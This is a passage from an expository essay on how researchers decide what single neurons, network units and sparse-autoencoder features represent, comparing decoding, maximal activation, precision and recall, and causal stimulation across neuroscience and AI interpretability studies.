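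This is better evidence that the information has a usable form, but it is still a correlation, and Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that it settles what the activity represents. If a second area received a copy of the same pattern and did not pass it on, the distances in that area would predict reaction times just as well.

### From activity patterns to single units

Much of this criticism does not apply to single neurons. An electrode records spikes, which other neurons receive, whereas no neuron receives a voxel's signal. A linear classifier given a single spike count can only set a threshold, so it has little scope to exploit information that the brain may not use.

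An experimenter may be able to distinguish responses that the rest of the brain cannot. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, imagines a neuron that fires 50 spikes per second to green and 100 to blue, connected to neurons that respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. If the two colours are equally common, the firing rate gives an experimenter one bit of information about the colour and gives the next neurons none. Maximal activation gives "blue" as the neuron's content and decoding gives a colour for each rate, but the brain loses the difference at the next neurons.

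How much of a neuron's response the brain uses can also change from hour to hour. deCharms and Zador describe a neuron with finely tuned responses to complex sounds. During sleep, its only effect is to startle the animal when there is a loud noise, so they say that it signals only the start of a loud noise to the sleeping animal. On their account, the neuron's content changes when the animal falls asleep, even though its tuning curve does not. One could instead say that the neuron still represents the sounds and that the sleeping animal ignores most of them.

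### Brette's criticism of the coding metaphor

Brette (2019) argues in *Neural coding* that talk of what the brain can decode is still a metaphor, and a misleading one. An experimenter who decodes spikes turns them back into a fact about the stimulus, such as its orientation in degrees, but the brain does not. If part of the brain did read the spikes as a code, we would have to explain how that part understood them, which would lead to an infinite regress.

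This resembles Nizami's complaint about little people in the brain. Brette also discusses an example that is awkward for both methods. Cells in the heart fire faster when an animal runs faster. We could plot their tuning curve for running speed, or decode the speed from their spikes, yet it seems wrong to say that the cells encode it. Two of Brette's critics, Schultz and Gava, answer that a reasonable analysis would not choose running speed as the variable. Brette replies that we still need to explain what makes an analysis reasonable.

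Brette also doubts that the world simply supplies stimuli for the brain to encode, because animals and their environments affect each other. This is a particular problem for decoding, because the natural base rates then depend partly on what the unit does. For example, a predator that turns away whenever its "bee" state is active will see fewer bees.

De Wit and colleagues defend a more careful use of the decoding metaphor, in which researchers ask what the rest of the brain could decode from a response, rather than what an experimenter could. Brette objects that "decode" is still not literal. But the useful part of the proposal can be restated as a causal question without assuming that anything reads the response. We can ask whether later neurons behave differently when a unit fires 100 spikes instead of 50. The answer would show which differences in firing affect later neurons, but not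 what those differences mean.

### Content and function

deCharms and Zador require a representation to have both content, which is the information it carries, and a function, which is its effect on thought or behaviour. The neuron without an axon has content but no function. They also describe the reverse, a neuron that fires ten times a second to keep a circuit in step. Without it the circuit fails, but its firing does not vary with anything the animal senses or does, so it carries no information about either.

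Random noise can help to show whether a response has a function. Suppose each of the two MT neurons responds to the stimulus, s, plus its own noise, n, and the animal's behaviour, b, follows the neuron with the axon:

r₁ = s + n₁,  r₂ = s + n₂,  b = r₁

If the stimulus and the noise vary equally, the neuron without an axon (r₂) has a correlation of 0.5 with behaviour, because both depend on the stimulus. If the experimenter shows the same stimulus every time, that correlation falls to zero, while the other neuron's stays at 1. Experiments with barely detectable motion have found a weaker link of this kind. The responses of single MT neurons predicted a monkey's individual decisions with modest reliability.

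The test fails if the neurons share their noise. Only an experiment that changes the firing can then tell the neurons apart, as deCharms and Zador point out for two identical signals.

The heart cells are harder to exclude than the neuron without an axon. Their firing carries information about running speed, and it also affects how fast the heart pumps and therefore how long the animal can keep running. We could call this effect on behaviour too indirect to count, but then we would need a rule for how direct an effect has to be.

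### Four dimensions of representation

Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, a 2026 article in Nature Reviews Neuroscience, sort the evidence for representation into four "dimensions". Three of them describe how a response, r, relates to the feature it may represent, s, and to other features, n:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

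invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

H is uncertainty in bits, so sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. Invariance is 1 if other features explain none of the variation that remains once we know s. The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether later processes use the information. It has no formula of this kind because use is a matter of cause and effect.

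Their running example is a neural response to the ripeness of apples. Suppose half the apples are ripe, 90% of the ripe ones and 10% of the unripe ones are red, and a unit fires for every red apple and no others. Its sensitivity to ripeness is 0.53, which looks fairly high. But the unit is a colour detector, because among apples of one colour its firing carries no information about ripeness, and its invariance to colour is zero.

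Decoder accuracy measures sensitivity. Specificity depends on how well an encoding model, such as a tuning curve, predicts the response. Maximal activation uses only the peak of that curve, so it does not measure specificity by itself, and the response of a unit with a clear preferred stimulus may still vary mostly for other reasons. Neither decoding nor maximal activation tests functionality. Sensitivity and specificity are also not independent evidence, because each is the same mutual information divided by a different quantity, so if one is above zero, the other is too.

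They can still rank variables differently, which bears on the tendency of mutual information to favour the most detailed variable. Here are both measures for the units DOG and MAMMAL, with the same 1,000 encounters as before:

| Variable | DOG: sensitivity | DOG: specificity | MAMMAL: sensitivity | MAMMAL: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or not | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Mammal or not | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
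| Dog, other mammal, or neither | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Specificity slightly favours the three-way variable for both units. Sensitivity gives the answers we would expect, "dog or not" for DOG and "mammal or not" for MAMMAL, because it penalises a variable for detail that the unit does not track. Pohl and colleagues do not propose sensitivity as a theory of content, and it would not work as one without restrictions, because a variable that the response determines completely, such as "whatever makes this unit fire, or not", would score a perfect 1 if the unit were reliable enough.

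One example is numerosity, the number of things in a collection, which many neuroscientists believe the parietal cortex represents. The activity of neurons there depends on numerosity, so they are sensitive to it. Their activity's lack of dependence on other factors suggests specificity. There is also evidence of functionality. Magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex impaired people's processing of numerosity, and monkeys stopped responding to numerosity when researchers used a drug to silence the neurons sensitive to it.

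Researchers disagree about how invariant responses to number are. Some experiments found the same responses whether people saw or heard the items, and whether the number appeared as a symbol or as a group of things. In another experiment, the number to which an area responded most depended on the size of the items, so the area may represent a mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that these findings could be consistent if neurons become tuned to number specifically when the task requires it. A unit's label would then depend on the task, much as the label of deCharms and Zador's sound neuron depends on whether the animal is awake.

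### Why not something closer to the neuron?

Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories based on statistical dependence imply that neurons represent causes that are too close to them. A response in a face area may depend strongly on faces, but it normally depends even more strongly on activity in the thalamus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. By the same reasoning, it depends more on things that look like faces than on faces.

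The mathematics supports them. If whether a thing is a face affects a unit only through how the thing looks, the unit's firing cannot carry more information about whether it is a face than about how it looks. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 things an animal sees are faces. Of these, 95 look like faces and five are too dark or too well hidden. Nine of the other 900 things also look like faces. If the unit fires to 90% of the things that look like faces and 2% of the rest, its firing carries 0.33 bits of information about whether a thing looks like a face and 0.28 bits about whether it is one.

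Eliasmith avoids the conclusion that a neuron represents the thalamus by allowing only causes outside the nervous system to be represented. Artiga and Sebastián object that this leaves light and appearances as candidates for what the neuron represents, and wrongly excludes neurons that do represent states of the brain or body. They also reject Rupert's restriction to natural kinds, arguing that light and neural states remain candidates if they are natural kinds, and that no mental state could represent them if they are not.

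Heemskerk's theory (maxMI) selects the external variable with the most mutual information. Heemskerk denies that perception is a Markov chain, a series of steps in which each depends only on the one before, and the mathematical result holds only for such chains. Suppose a face is present half the time, and three independent cues (an outline, a voice and a movement, say) each correctly indicate whether it is present 80% of the time. A unit that follows the majority of the cues shares more information with the presence of a face (0.52 bits) than with any one cue (0.37 bits).

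The denial therefore answers the objection for single cues, but not for combinations of cues. In the same example, any two cues together share 0.68 bits with the unit, and all three share 1 bit. "Looks like a face" is a combination of many cues, so Artiga and Sebastián's objection still holds in its most important form.

Restricting maxMI to candidates relevant to the system's function could exclude appearances, if the function is to find faces and not face-like things. But then the function determines that the content is the distant cause rather than the nearby one, and as Artiga and Sebastián say, it becomes unclear what the information contributes.

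Their other objection is that these theories do not explain why a state represents anything. A theory may explain why a neuron represents vertical lines instead of circles, assuming that it represents something. But almost everything carries information about its causes and effects without being a representation. They compare this to a theory of consciousness that explains why someone sees blue and not red, but not why the person has any experience.

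This is a serious gap in a theory that uses only statistical dependence. It is less serious for maxMI, which also requires a function, although this requirement supports Artiga and Sebastián's claim that information alone is not enough.

### Functions past and present

Pressing on an eye can make a person see light, presumably because the pressure makes neurons in the retina fire. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, point out that "light or pressure" should therefore predict those neurons' responses better than "light" alone, but neuroscientists would find it absurd to say that the retina represents touch. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neural data can show which of two such descriptions is correct, because a defender of "light" can always call the response to pressure a misrepresentation.

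We cannot decide between them from behaviour either. They imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and that swims towards whichever receptors are active. Its behaviour fits "light" and "light or touch" equally well. If its ancestors tended to find food in well-lit water, and swimming towards a touch brought no similar benefit, we have a reason to call the receptors light detectors.

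That explanation uses historical function, the effect that led evolution or learning to preserve a trait. Heemskerk prefers Cummins's functions, which depend only on what a part does for the system now. The two usually agree, but they can differ when circumstances change. If the creature's food moved to dark water, its receptors would keep their historical function but no longer help it feed.

Usher gives a real example of such a change from Freedman and colleagues (2001), in which prefrontal neurons switched from responding to cats to responding to long-legged animals after retraining. On a view based on the neurons' present role, they now represent long legs if they contribute that information to the new task. A historical theory can reach the same conclusion by counting the retraining as part of the history. The switch, which Usher took as evidence against historical theories, is therefore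 evidence only against those on which the first training fixes the content permanently. The change in selectivity is also correlational, so it doesn't show that the monkeys used these neurons to perform either task.

Both kinds of function handle the bee case better than probabilities do. Avoiding bees protects the predator from stings, as it protected its ancestors, while avoiding a harmless dronefly only makes it miss a meal. Its state can therefore mean "bee" even if most of the insects that trigger it are droneflies. Heemskerk argues that present-day functions allow for error in general. But these functions depend on which ability we want to explain. Avoiding a dronefly is a mistake if the ability is avoiding stings, but not if it is avoiding insects that look like bees.

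### Whether content is only a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that content is nothing more than such choices. As Heemskerk reconstructs her view, a neuroscientist who says that a neuron represents faces could equally have said "two dots above a curved line", and chooses "faces" because it shows readers why the research matters. On this view, content is a "gloss" on the real explanation, which consists of the mathematical function the neuron computes, the mechanism that computes it, and what the neuron's activity varies with.

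Egan would count content as part of the explanation only if scientists needed it to tell one state from another, and if it were fixed by a relation in nature rather than by convenience. Heemskerk accepts these conditions and argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in macaques meets them. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as the height of the eyes) and 25 for its appearance (such as the texture of the skin). Each cell in effect multiplied these numbers by its own weights and added up the results, an operation called a dot product. Some cells had larger weights for shape and others for appearance. Heemskerk argues that only content distinguishes the two types, since both compute a dot product.

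This part of the reply is weak because dot products with different weights are different mathematical functions, just as 2x + y differs from x + 2y. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and answers that only the cells' responses to shape and appearance explain why the weights have those values. But Egan's explanation already includes the facts about what a cell's activity varies with.

Heemskerk argues more convincingly that those facts are too numerous to explain anything by themselves. Faces usually appear with hands, for example, but hands have no role in recognising faces. We can narrow the candidates by considering what earlier areas can detect and what later areas can decode, neither of which depends on a scientist's convenience. The evidence is incomplete, however. Chang and Tsao showed that they could reconstruct a face from about 200 cells, but only proposed that the monkey's brain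 reads the cells in the same way.

Heemskerk also concedes that "face" is shorthand for what these cells represent, which is a precisely defined arrangement of features. That content is closer to Artiga and Sebastián's "face-looking thing" than to "face".

### Stimulating and silencing neurons

To find out whether the brain uses a neuron's firing, an experimenter can change the firing while leaving the stimulus alone. If the behaviour changes too, the stimulus cannot be the reason. Salzman and colleagues (1990) electrically stimulated MT neurons with a known preferred direction while monkeys judged the direction of motion, and the monkeys' answers shifted towards that direction. This shows that the firing affected the judgement and that the rest of the brain used the extra spikes as evidence of motion in the neurons' preferred direction. The label from maximal activation was therefore a good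 guide to how the brain used these neurons, at least in this task.

Electrical stimulation usually affects many neurons at once, but Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, stimulated one at a time. They trained rats to respond to a weak current in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and then made single neurons fire short bursts of spikes. The rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation, and on average a single neuron produced a response on 5% of trials. The effect varied greatly from neuron to neuron. So one neuron can change what an animal does, though usually not by much. But the rats could report only that something had happened, so the experiment does not show what any of the neurons represented.

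Silencing a neuron, unlike stimulating it, shows whether a behaviour depends on it. But silencing alone cannot distinguish a neuron that carries information from one that only keeps the circuit's activity coordinated. Stimulation can reveal more about what information neurons carry when different neurons are expected to have different effects. According to Pohl and colleagues, stimulating place cells for a location where rats had found rewards made the rats behave as they would at that location, even when they were elsewhere.

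Experiments like these could also help when maximal activation and decoding disagree, as they did for the unit that responds to a rare stimulus, A, and a common one, B. Maximal activation gave A and decoding gave B. If A is a predator, B is the wind, and stimulating the unit makes the animal run, then the animal treats the firing as a sign of a predator. Running may be worthwhile even if the wind causes 68% of the firings.

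The same experiment would be less useful for the predator and the bees. If stimulating the predator's "bee" state made it back away, that would be equally consistent with the state meaning "bee", "bee-looking thing" or "something that stings".

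## Tests in artificial neural networks

Changing the firing of a single neuron is difficult, and electrode recordings don't show how the neuron would have responded to a million other pictures. In an artificial network, researchers can easily record every unit on every training image, or set any unit to any value and run the same input again to see what changes. They also know the base rates exactly, because they can count the inputs.

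In a network that classifies images, the designers assign each unit in the last layer to one category. Researchers can therefore test a labelling method on units whose meaning they already know.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers who study brains and those who study artificial neural networks have both found that knowing what individual units respond to is often not enough to explain how the system computes.

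### Precision and recall

Most researchers who label network units start with maximal activation. They run a large collection of inputs through the network, take the ten or twenty that activate a unit most, and look for what these have in common. Some synthesise images that activate the unit as strongly as possible, so that the label depends less on which photographs are in the collection.

To check a label such as "dog", they choose a threshold of activation and count the inputs above it:

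precision = P(dog | unit above threshold)

recall = P(unit above threshold | dog)

Precision is a backward probability and recall is a forward one.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs show dogs. A unit exceeds its threshold on 60 of the dog inputs and on 240 others, and 19 of the 20 inputs that activate it most strongly show dogs.

| Inputs counted | Dogs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
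| The 20 strongest | 19 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| All 300 above the threshold | 60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Four out of five inputs that activate the unit above its threshold are not dogs, and 40% of dogs don't activate it that strongly, so someone who looked only at the 20 strongest activations would mistake the unit for a dog detector.

Base rates explain most of the difference between the rows. An input showing a dog is about 1,900 times as likely as another input to reach the top 20, so most of the top 20 show dogs even though other inputs are 99 times as common. But it is only 25 times as likely to exceed the threshold, so most inputs above the threshold don't show dogs. If half of the inputs showed dogs, precision at the threshold would be 0.96, and recall would still be 0.60.

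Counting the dogs among the inputs that activate the unit most strongly is a kind of decoding, since it measures what is present when the unit responds in a certain way. But the count leaves out 280 of the 300 inputs that put the unit above its threshold.

### The monarch butterfly unit

A real unit can look just as different from one measure to the next. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures of selectivity to the same units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, and analysed 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. One unit passed that test easily for monarch butterflies:

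| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest images that show monarchs | 98% (59 of 60) |
| Average activation for monarchs, compared with other images | 24 times as high |
| Share of all monarchs that are among the 60 strongest images | 5% (59 of 1,241) |
| Share of all monarchs that do not activate the unit at all | 6% (72 of 1,241) |

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, meaning the one with the largest gap between the share of monarchs above it and the share of other images above it. The gap was large, at 0.82, but they report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs. (Their other figures imply slightly less, at most 98.7%.) This can happen because the other images are 580 times as common as monarchs. If a tenth of the other images exceed the threshold, they outnumber the monarchs above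 it by about 60 to one.

The unit has high precision at one threshold and high recall at another, but neither threshold gives both. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit is not a butterfly detector and probably responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. This is a fair objection to the word "detector", but less clearly an objection to maximal activation, which requires only that monarchs activate the unit more than anything else does. With a thousand categories, nearly any unit will have low precision at a threshold that most members of its preferred category exceed.

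But the study also shows that maximal activation can lead to several interpretations of one unit. Gale and colleagues synthesised 100 images for each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. For 59% of the units in the output layer, at least 80% of the volunteers said yes. In the two hidden layers tested, this was true of only 3% and 4% of units. Even for those units, the object that people named usually did not match the category of the photograph that activated the unit most. For one unit, people saw dogs in the synthesised images and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

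### When a different text gives a different meaning

In language models, the sentences that most activate a unit can depend on which texts researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model from 2018, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date. In novels, they were about someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case.

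Other neurons gave similar results. The researchers chose 25 at random, and two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the sentences that activated a neuron most or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

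Random weighted mixtures of neurons showed patterns as often as single neurons did, in 82% of their sets. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron tracks that pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations throughout, so the ten sentences with the strongest activations tend to resemble one another in many ways unrelated to the neuron. The four collections also differ so much that a simple classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from.

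Labeling a neuron by its strongest responses across all four collections would often give a single label, but that label could be useless for predicting what the neuron responds to in a novel, because it would come from whichever collection contained the most extreme sentences. The ranges of the ten strongest activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two collections, so in most cases one collection's top ten all activated the neuron more than the other's.

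A decoder's answer also changes with the collection of texts, as we should expect, because the probability of an input given an activation depends on base rates. A reader who knows that the text is a novel can reasonably infer something different from the same activation than a reader who doesn't.

Some patterns did hold in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by how much they activated a neuron, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Of the neuron-word pairs, 1.9% showed such a trend in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% would show one in a single collection, and far fewer would in all four. So BERT's neurons do track some things across different kinds of text, but looking at ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

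The researchers recommend testing every label on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead uses one mixed collection, The Pile, and checks that a neuron's strongest examples come from at least two parts of it. The paper also acknowledges that all of a neuron's strongest examples could still come from one kind of text if the neuron reaches its highest activation only there. A wider range of inputs is therefore useful only if researchers also look at the responses within each part of the range.

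### Testing a description in words

Steven Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 descriptions from the top 0.6%, all of which had scored at least 0.8.

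For each description, Huang and colleagues used a language model to write sentences containing things that fitted it, and searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to 64% of the things that fitted their descriptions, which is a recall of 0.64 in the terms used for the dog unit. One neuron described as responding to days of the week, for example, failed to respond to "Thursday" in one sentence. Of the strings that activated the neurons, 50% fitted the descriptions, which is a precision of 0.50. Huang and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the description as a prediction about the neuron.

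The original scores were high because GPT-4 had to predict activations for only ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so they match the description. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

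*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turns this kind of failure into two tests for the measures themselves. One test makes a correct description too narrow by removing half of the inputs it covers. The other makes it too broad by adding as many random inputs as it already covers. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The results below for the dog unit assume that "dog" is the correct description.

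| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Half of the dogs | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Dogs and 100 random other inputs | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Recall is the same for a description that covers half of the dogs as for one that covers all of them, and precision is slightly higher for a description that is too broad. Of the three measures, only F1 falls both when the description is too narrow and when it is too broad.

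Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to 18 measures, using units from image and language networks as well as idealised units. The five that passed were F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and "intersection over union", which divides the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit by the number that do either. The other measures failed mostly on rare concepts. When a concept covered more than a tenth of the inputs, every measure except precision could detect a description that was too broad.

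The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of measure. When a description was too broad, the correlation fell for over 99% of real units if the researchers calculated it from random inputs, but for only 60% if half of the inputs were the unit's strongest examples, as in Bills and colleagues' scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each measure gave higher scores to correct descriptions of units with known meanings than to incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, precision for the strongest examples 0.67, and correlation using the half-and-half sample 0.66.

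The results also show a weakness in a popular test of descriptions, which generates new inputs from a description and checks whether they activate the unit. This test measures only recall, so it cannot detect a description that is too narrow. Lad and colleagues' test therefore could not distinguish a neuron that responds to eyes from one that responds to any glossy, dark ball. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises labels based on the strongest examples but tests its own labels on newly generated inputs, which seems to correct the bias from using the strongest examples while risking the acceptance of labels that are too narrow.

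Better measures used to be expensive because people had to judge many ordinary inputs as well as a few that strongly activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to choose the most useful inputs, which reduces the cost of a correlation-based human study from $108,000 to $720.

These tests measure how well a description predicts a unit's activation. A good description should do that whether or not the activation means anything, so the results do not by themselves support theories of content that combine both directions, such as Usher's.

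### Responses below the peak

The dog unit's label fits its strongest activations better than its ordinary ones, which seems to be common. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents an automatic method for labelling units in image networks, reports that the labels of its most interpretable units matched the 0.1% of images that activated them most strongly quite well. Images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to the label, especially when the label named something more complex than a colour.

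*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends the comparison to a unit's whole range of activation. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and found that about 85% responded to unrelated things at different levels of activation. An earlier study, which considered only the highest activations, found this for 31% of units. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a unit with labels at several levels has more chances to respond to something unrelated.

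Such a unit may still be useful to a decoder. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) shows that different concepts can activate the same neuron in a language model at different levels, and that these levels overlap little in the neurons that matter most for those concepts. A decoder could tell the concepts apart by the level of activation, while a label based on the peak would name only one of them. This goes further than the finding that face-network units helped to separate people, because the researchers looked at the middle levels separately.

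All of this evidence is correlational, but *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) adds an experiment. Some neurons in these models have unusually negative activations for one language. The experiment set neurons to their average values for a target language in an attempt to switch the model's output to that language. Only the neurons with negative activations, which a search for the highest activations would have missed, were effective for switching from English to another language. Those with positive activations mattered for producing English.

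The sign of an activation is partly a matter of convention, so a defender of maximal activation could reasonably call these negative peaks. The defender would then have to accept that both ends of the range count, as they do for neurons in V4. This would still not explain the neurons with different concepts at their middle levels.

Recent papers differ in which examples they use to describe a unit. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still bases each description on the five inputs with the strongest activations, although it then tests the description on other examples using F1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and adds five from each quarter of the range. It also tests descriptions on harder negative examples, which are texts that activate a similar unit but not the one being described.

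### Learned features in place of units

Because single units often respond to unrelated things, many researchers now label learned features instead of units. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the activations of a whole layer as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands or even a million. Each feature has an activation for every input, so researchers can look for the inputs that activate it most strongly, as they would for a unit.

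Features often have cleaner labels than units, but a clean label is little evidence of high recall, the share of matching texts that activate the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu collected 15 texts that activated each feature, used a language model to write ten similar texts, and measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. Among 1,347 features from a small language model, all with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

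Tian and colleagues tested whether some of the new texts had failed to activate a feature because they weren't similar enough to the originals. They showed people 62 of these texts, together with texts that had activated the feature. People rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated the feature.

Most of the features with clear labels have good recall, but a minority do not, and their strongest examples do not show which. The selection probably also favours simple features, since the researchers excluded those that did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. Average recall was lower in autoencoders with more features. One known reason is that a specific feature can take over from a general one. For example, a "maths" feature may be inactive when an "algebra" feature is active. The "maths" label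 is then still correct for the inputs that activate the feature, but an input can contain maths without activating it.

Researchers calculate a learned feature's activation from a whole layer, so the feature is not part of the network in the way that a unit is. Later units receive the layer's activations rather than the feature's, much as no neuron receives a voxel's signal. To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the output changes.

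### What a unit does to the output

Huang and colleagues tried this with groups of neurons that GPT-4 had described, on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For example, if a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons with relevant descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, and no single neuron changed the answer.

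Selection worked better when it was based on how closely neurons' activations followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The failure was therefore partly due to the descriptions, and a closer statistical relation to the input did help find neurons that the model used.

A single neuron can also affect a model's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes one that helps a language model name the capital of an American state. Changing this neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of examples. The researchers had chosen the neuron by its estimated effect on the output. The description based on what activates it, the word "is" when referring to state capitals, is a much less helpful guide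 to what it does.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a description of a feature should cover both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the model's output. One of their examples is a feature that responds to sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

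Researchers compared descriptions based on a feature's strongest inputs with descriptions based on the words it promotes. To find those words, they either raised the feature's activation and recorded which words became more likely, or calculated them from the network's weights. They tested each description on inputs by generating sentences that, according to the description, should or should not activate the feature. They also tested it on outputs by having a language model use the description to pick which of three sets of texts was written while the feature was active, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

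Descriptions based on inputs usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining them generally did best on both. The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the output description was either more general or added something the input description lacked.

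Output descriptions also helped to find inputs that activate features. Some features seem "dead" because nothing in a large collection of text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new inputs using the words that these features promote or suppress, and these inputs activated 62% of the dead features in one part of the model, though only 9% in another. Features that seemed to have no preferred stimulus therefore often had one that the collection didn't include.

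Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features that respond most strongly to the words associated with them rarely also promote those words in the output. Features that respond to their associated words are common in early layers, and features that promote them in later ones. One early feature responds to the word "primary", but strengthening it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature makes the model write about hair, although "hair" is not among the words that activate it most.

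A language model predicts the next word, so the hair feature may respond to text in which "hair" is likely to come next. If so, the feature's label again depends on which variable the researcher chooses to decode. Decoding the next word from the feature's activation would give "hair", while decoding the current word would not.

By contrast, when Salzman and colleagues stimulated MT neurons, the effect matched the neurons' preferred direction. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why we cannot count on such a match. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the second. Both predict the output perfectly, yet changing the first does not affect it. This is the same situation as deCharms and Zador's two identical neurons, one of which has no axon. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general,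 activations recorded on ordinary inputs do not determine the effect of changing a feature, or even whether that effect is positive or negative.

They also measured how large the problem is in four language models. They predicted how removing each feature would change the probability of the correct answer, using either the correlation between the feature's activation and that probability or the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature. The gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the correlation. The correlation did so badly partly because it used only a feature's activation at the end of the prompt, where many features are never active, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

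*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly concludes that the features with the highest correlations are not the best for controlling a model. Arad and colleagues improved their control two- to threefold by leaving out features with little effect on the output.

These experiments are good evidence that neither precision nor recall shows how a network uses a unit. They do not show that a unit's meaning is its effect on the output, because removing a unit that carries no information, like deCharms and Zador's neuron that only keeps a circuit synchronized, could also change the output.

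### What does not carry over to brains

Precision and recall are calculated the same way for neurons, but some of the evidence depends on how networks work. A network normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same input. The forward probability for a single picture is therefore either 0 or 1, and the dog unit's recall of 0.60 means it always responds to 60 of the dogs and never to the other 40. A neuron with a recall of 0.60 might instead respond to every dog on 60% of trials. Averaging over several trials or several similar neurons would then give a better answer, but averaging would not help with the network unit. Noise and counting time affect whether a neuron is most informative at its peak, but the results about them have no direct counterpart in these networks.

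How selective units become may also depend on the task. According to Gale and colleagues, small recurrent networks that had to hold several words in memory at once developed units that responded perfectly selectively to one letter or word. AlexNet, which processes one image at a time, had no such units. The cortex also has to hold several things in memory at once, so it might have more selective units than an image classifier. But the recurrent networks were much smaller than AlexNet, and Gale and colleagues accept that size could explain the difference.

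The peak may also reveal less about a neuron than about a network unit, as Gondur and colleagues' test with preferred images suggested.

Researchers know what a network's training set contained and what the training rewarded, so they can establish base rates and the consequences of mistakes more easily for a network than for an animal.
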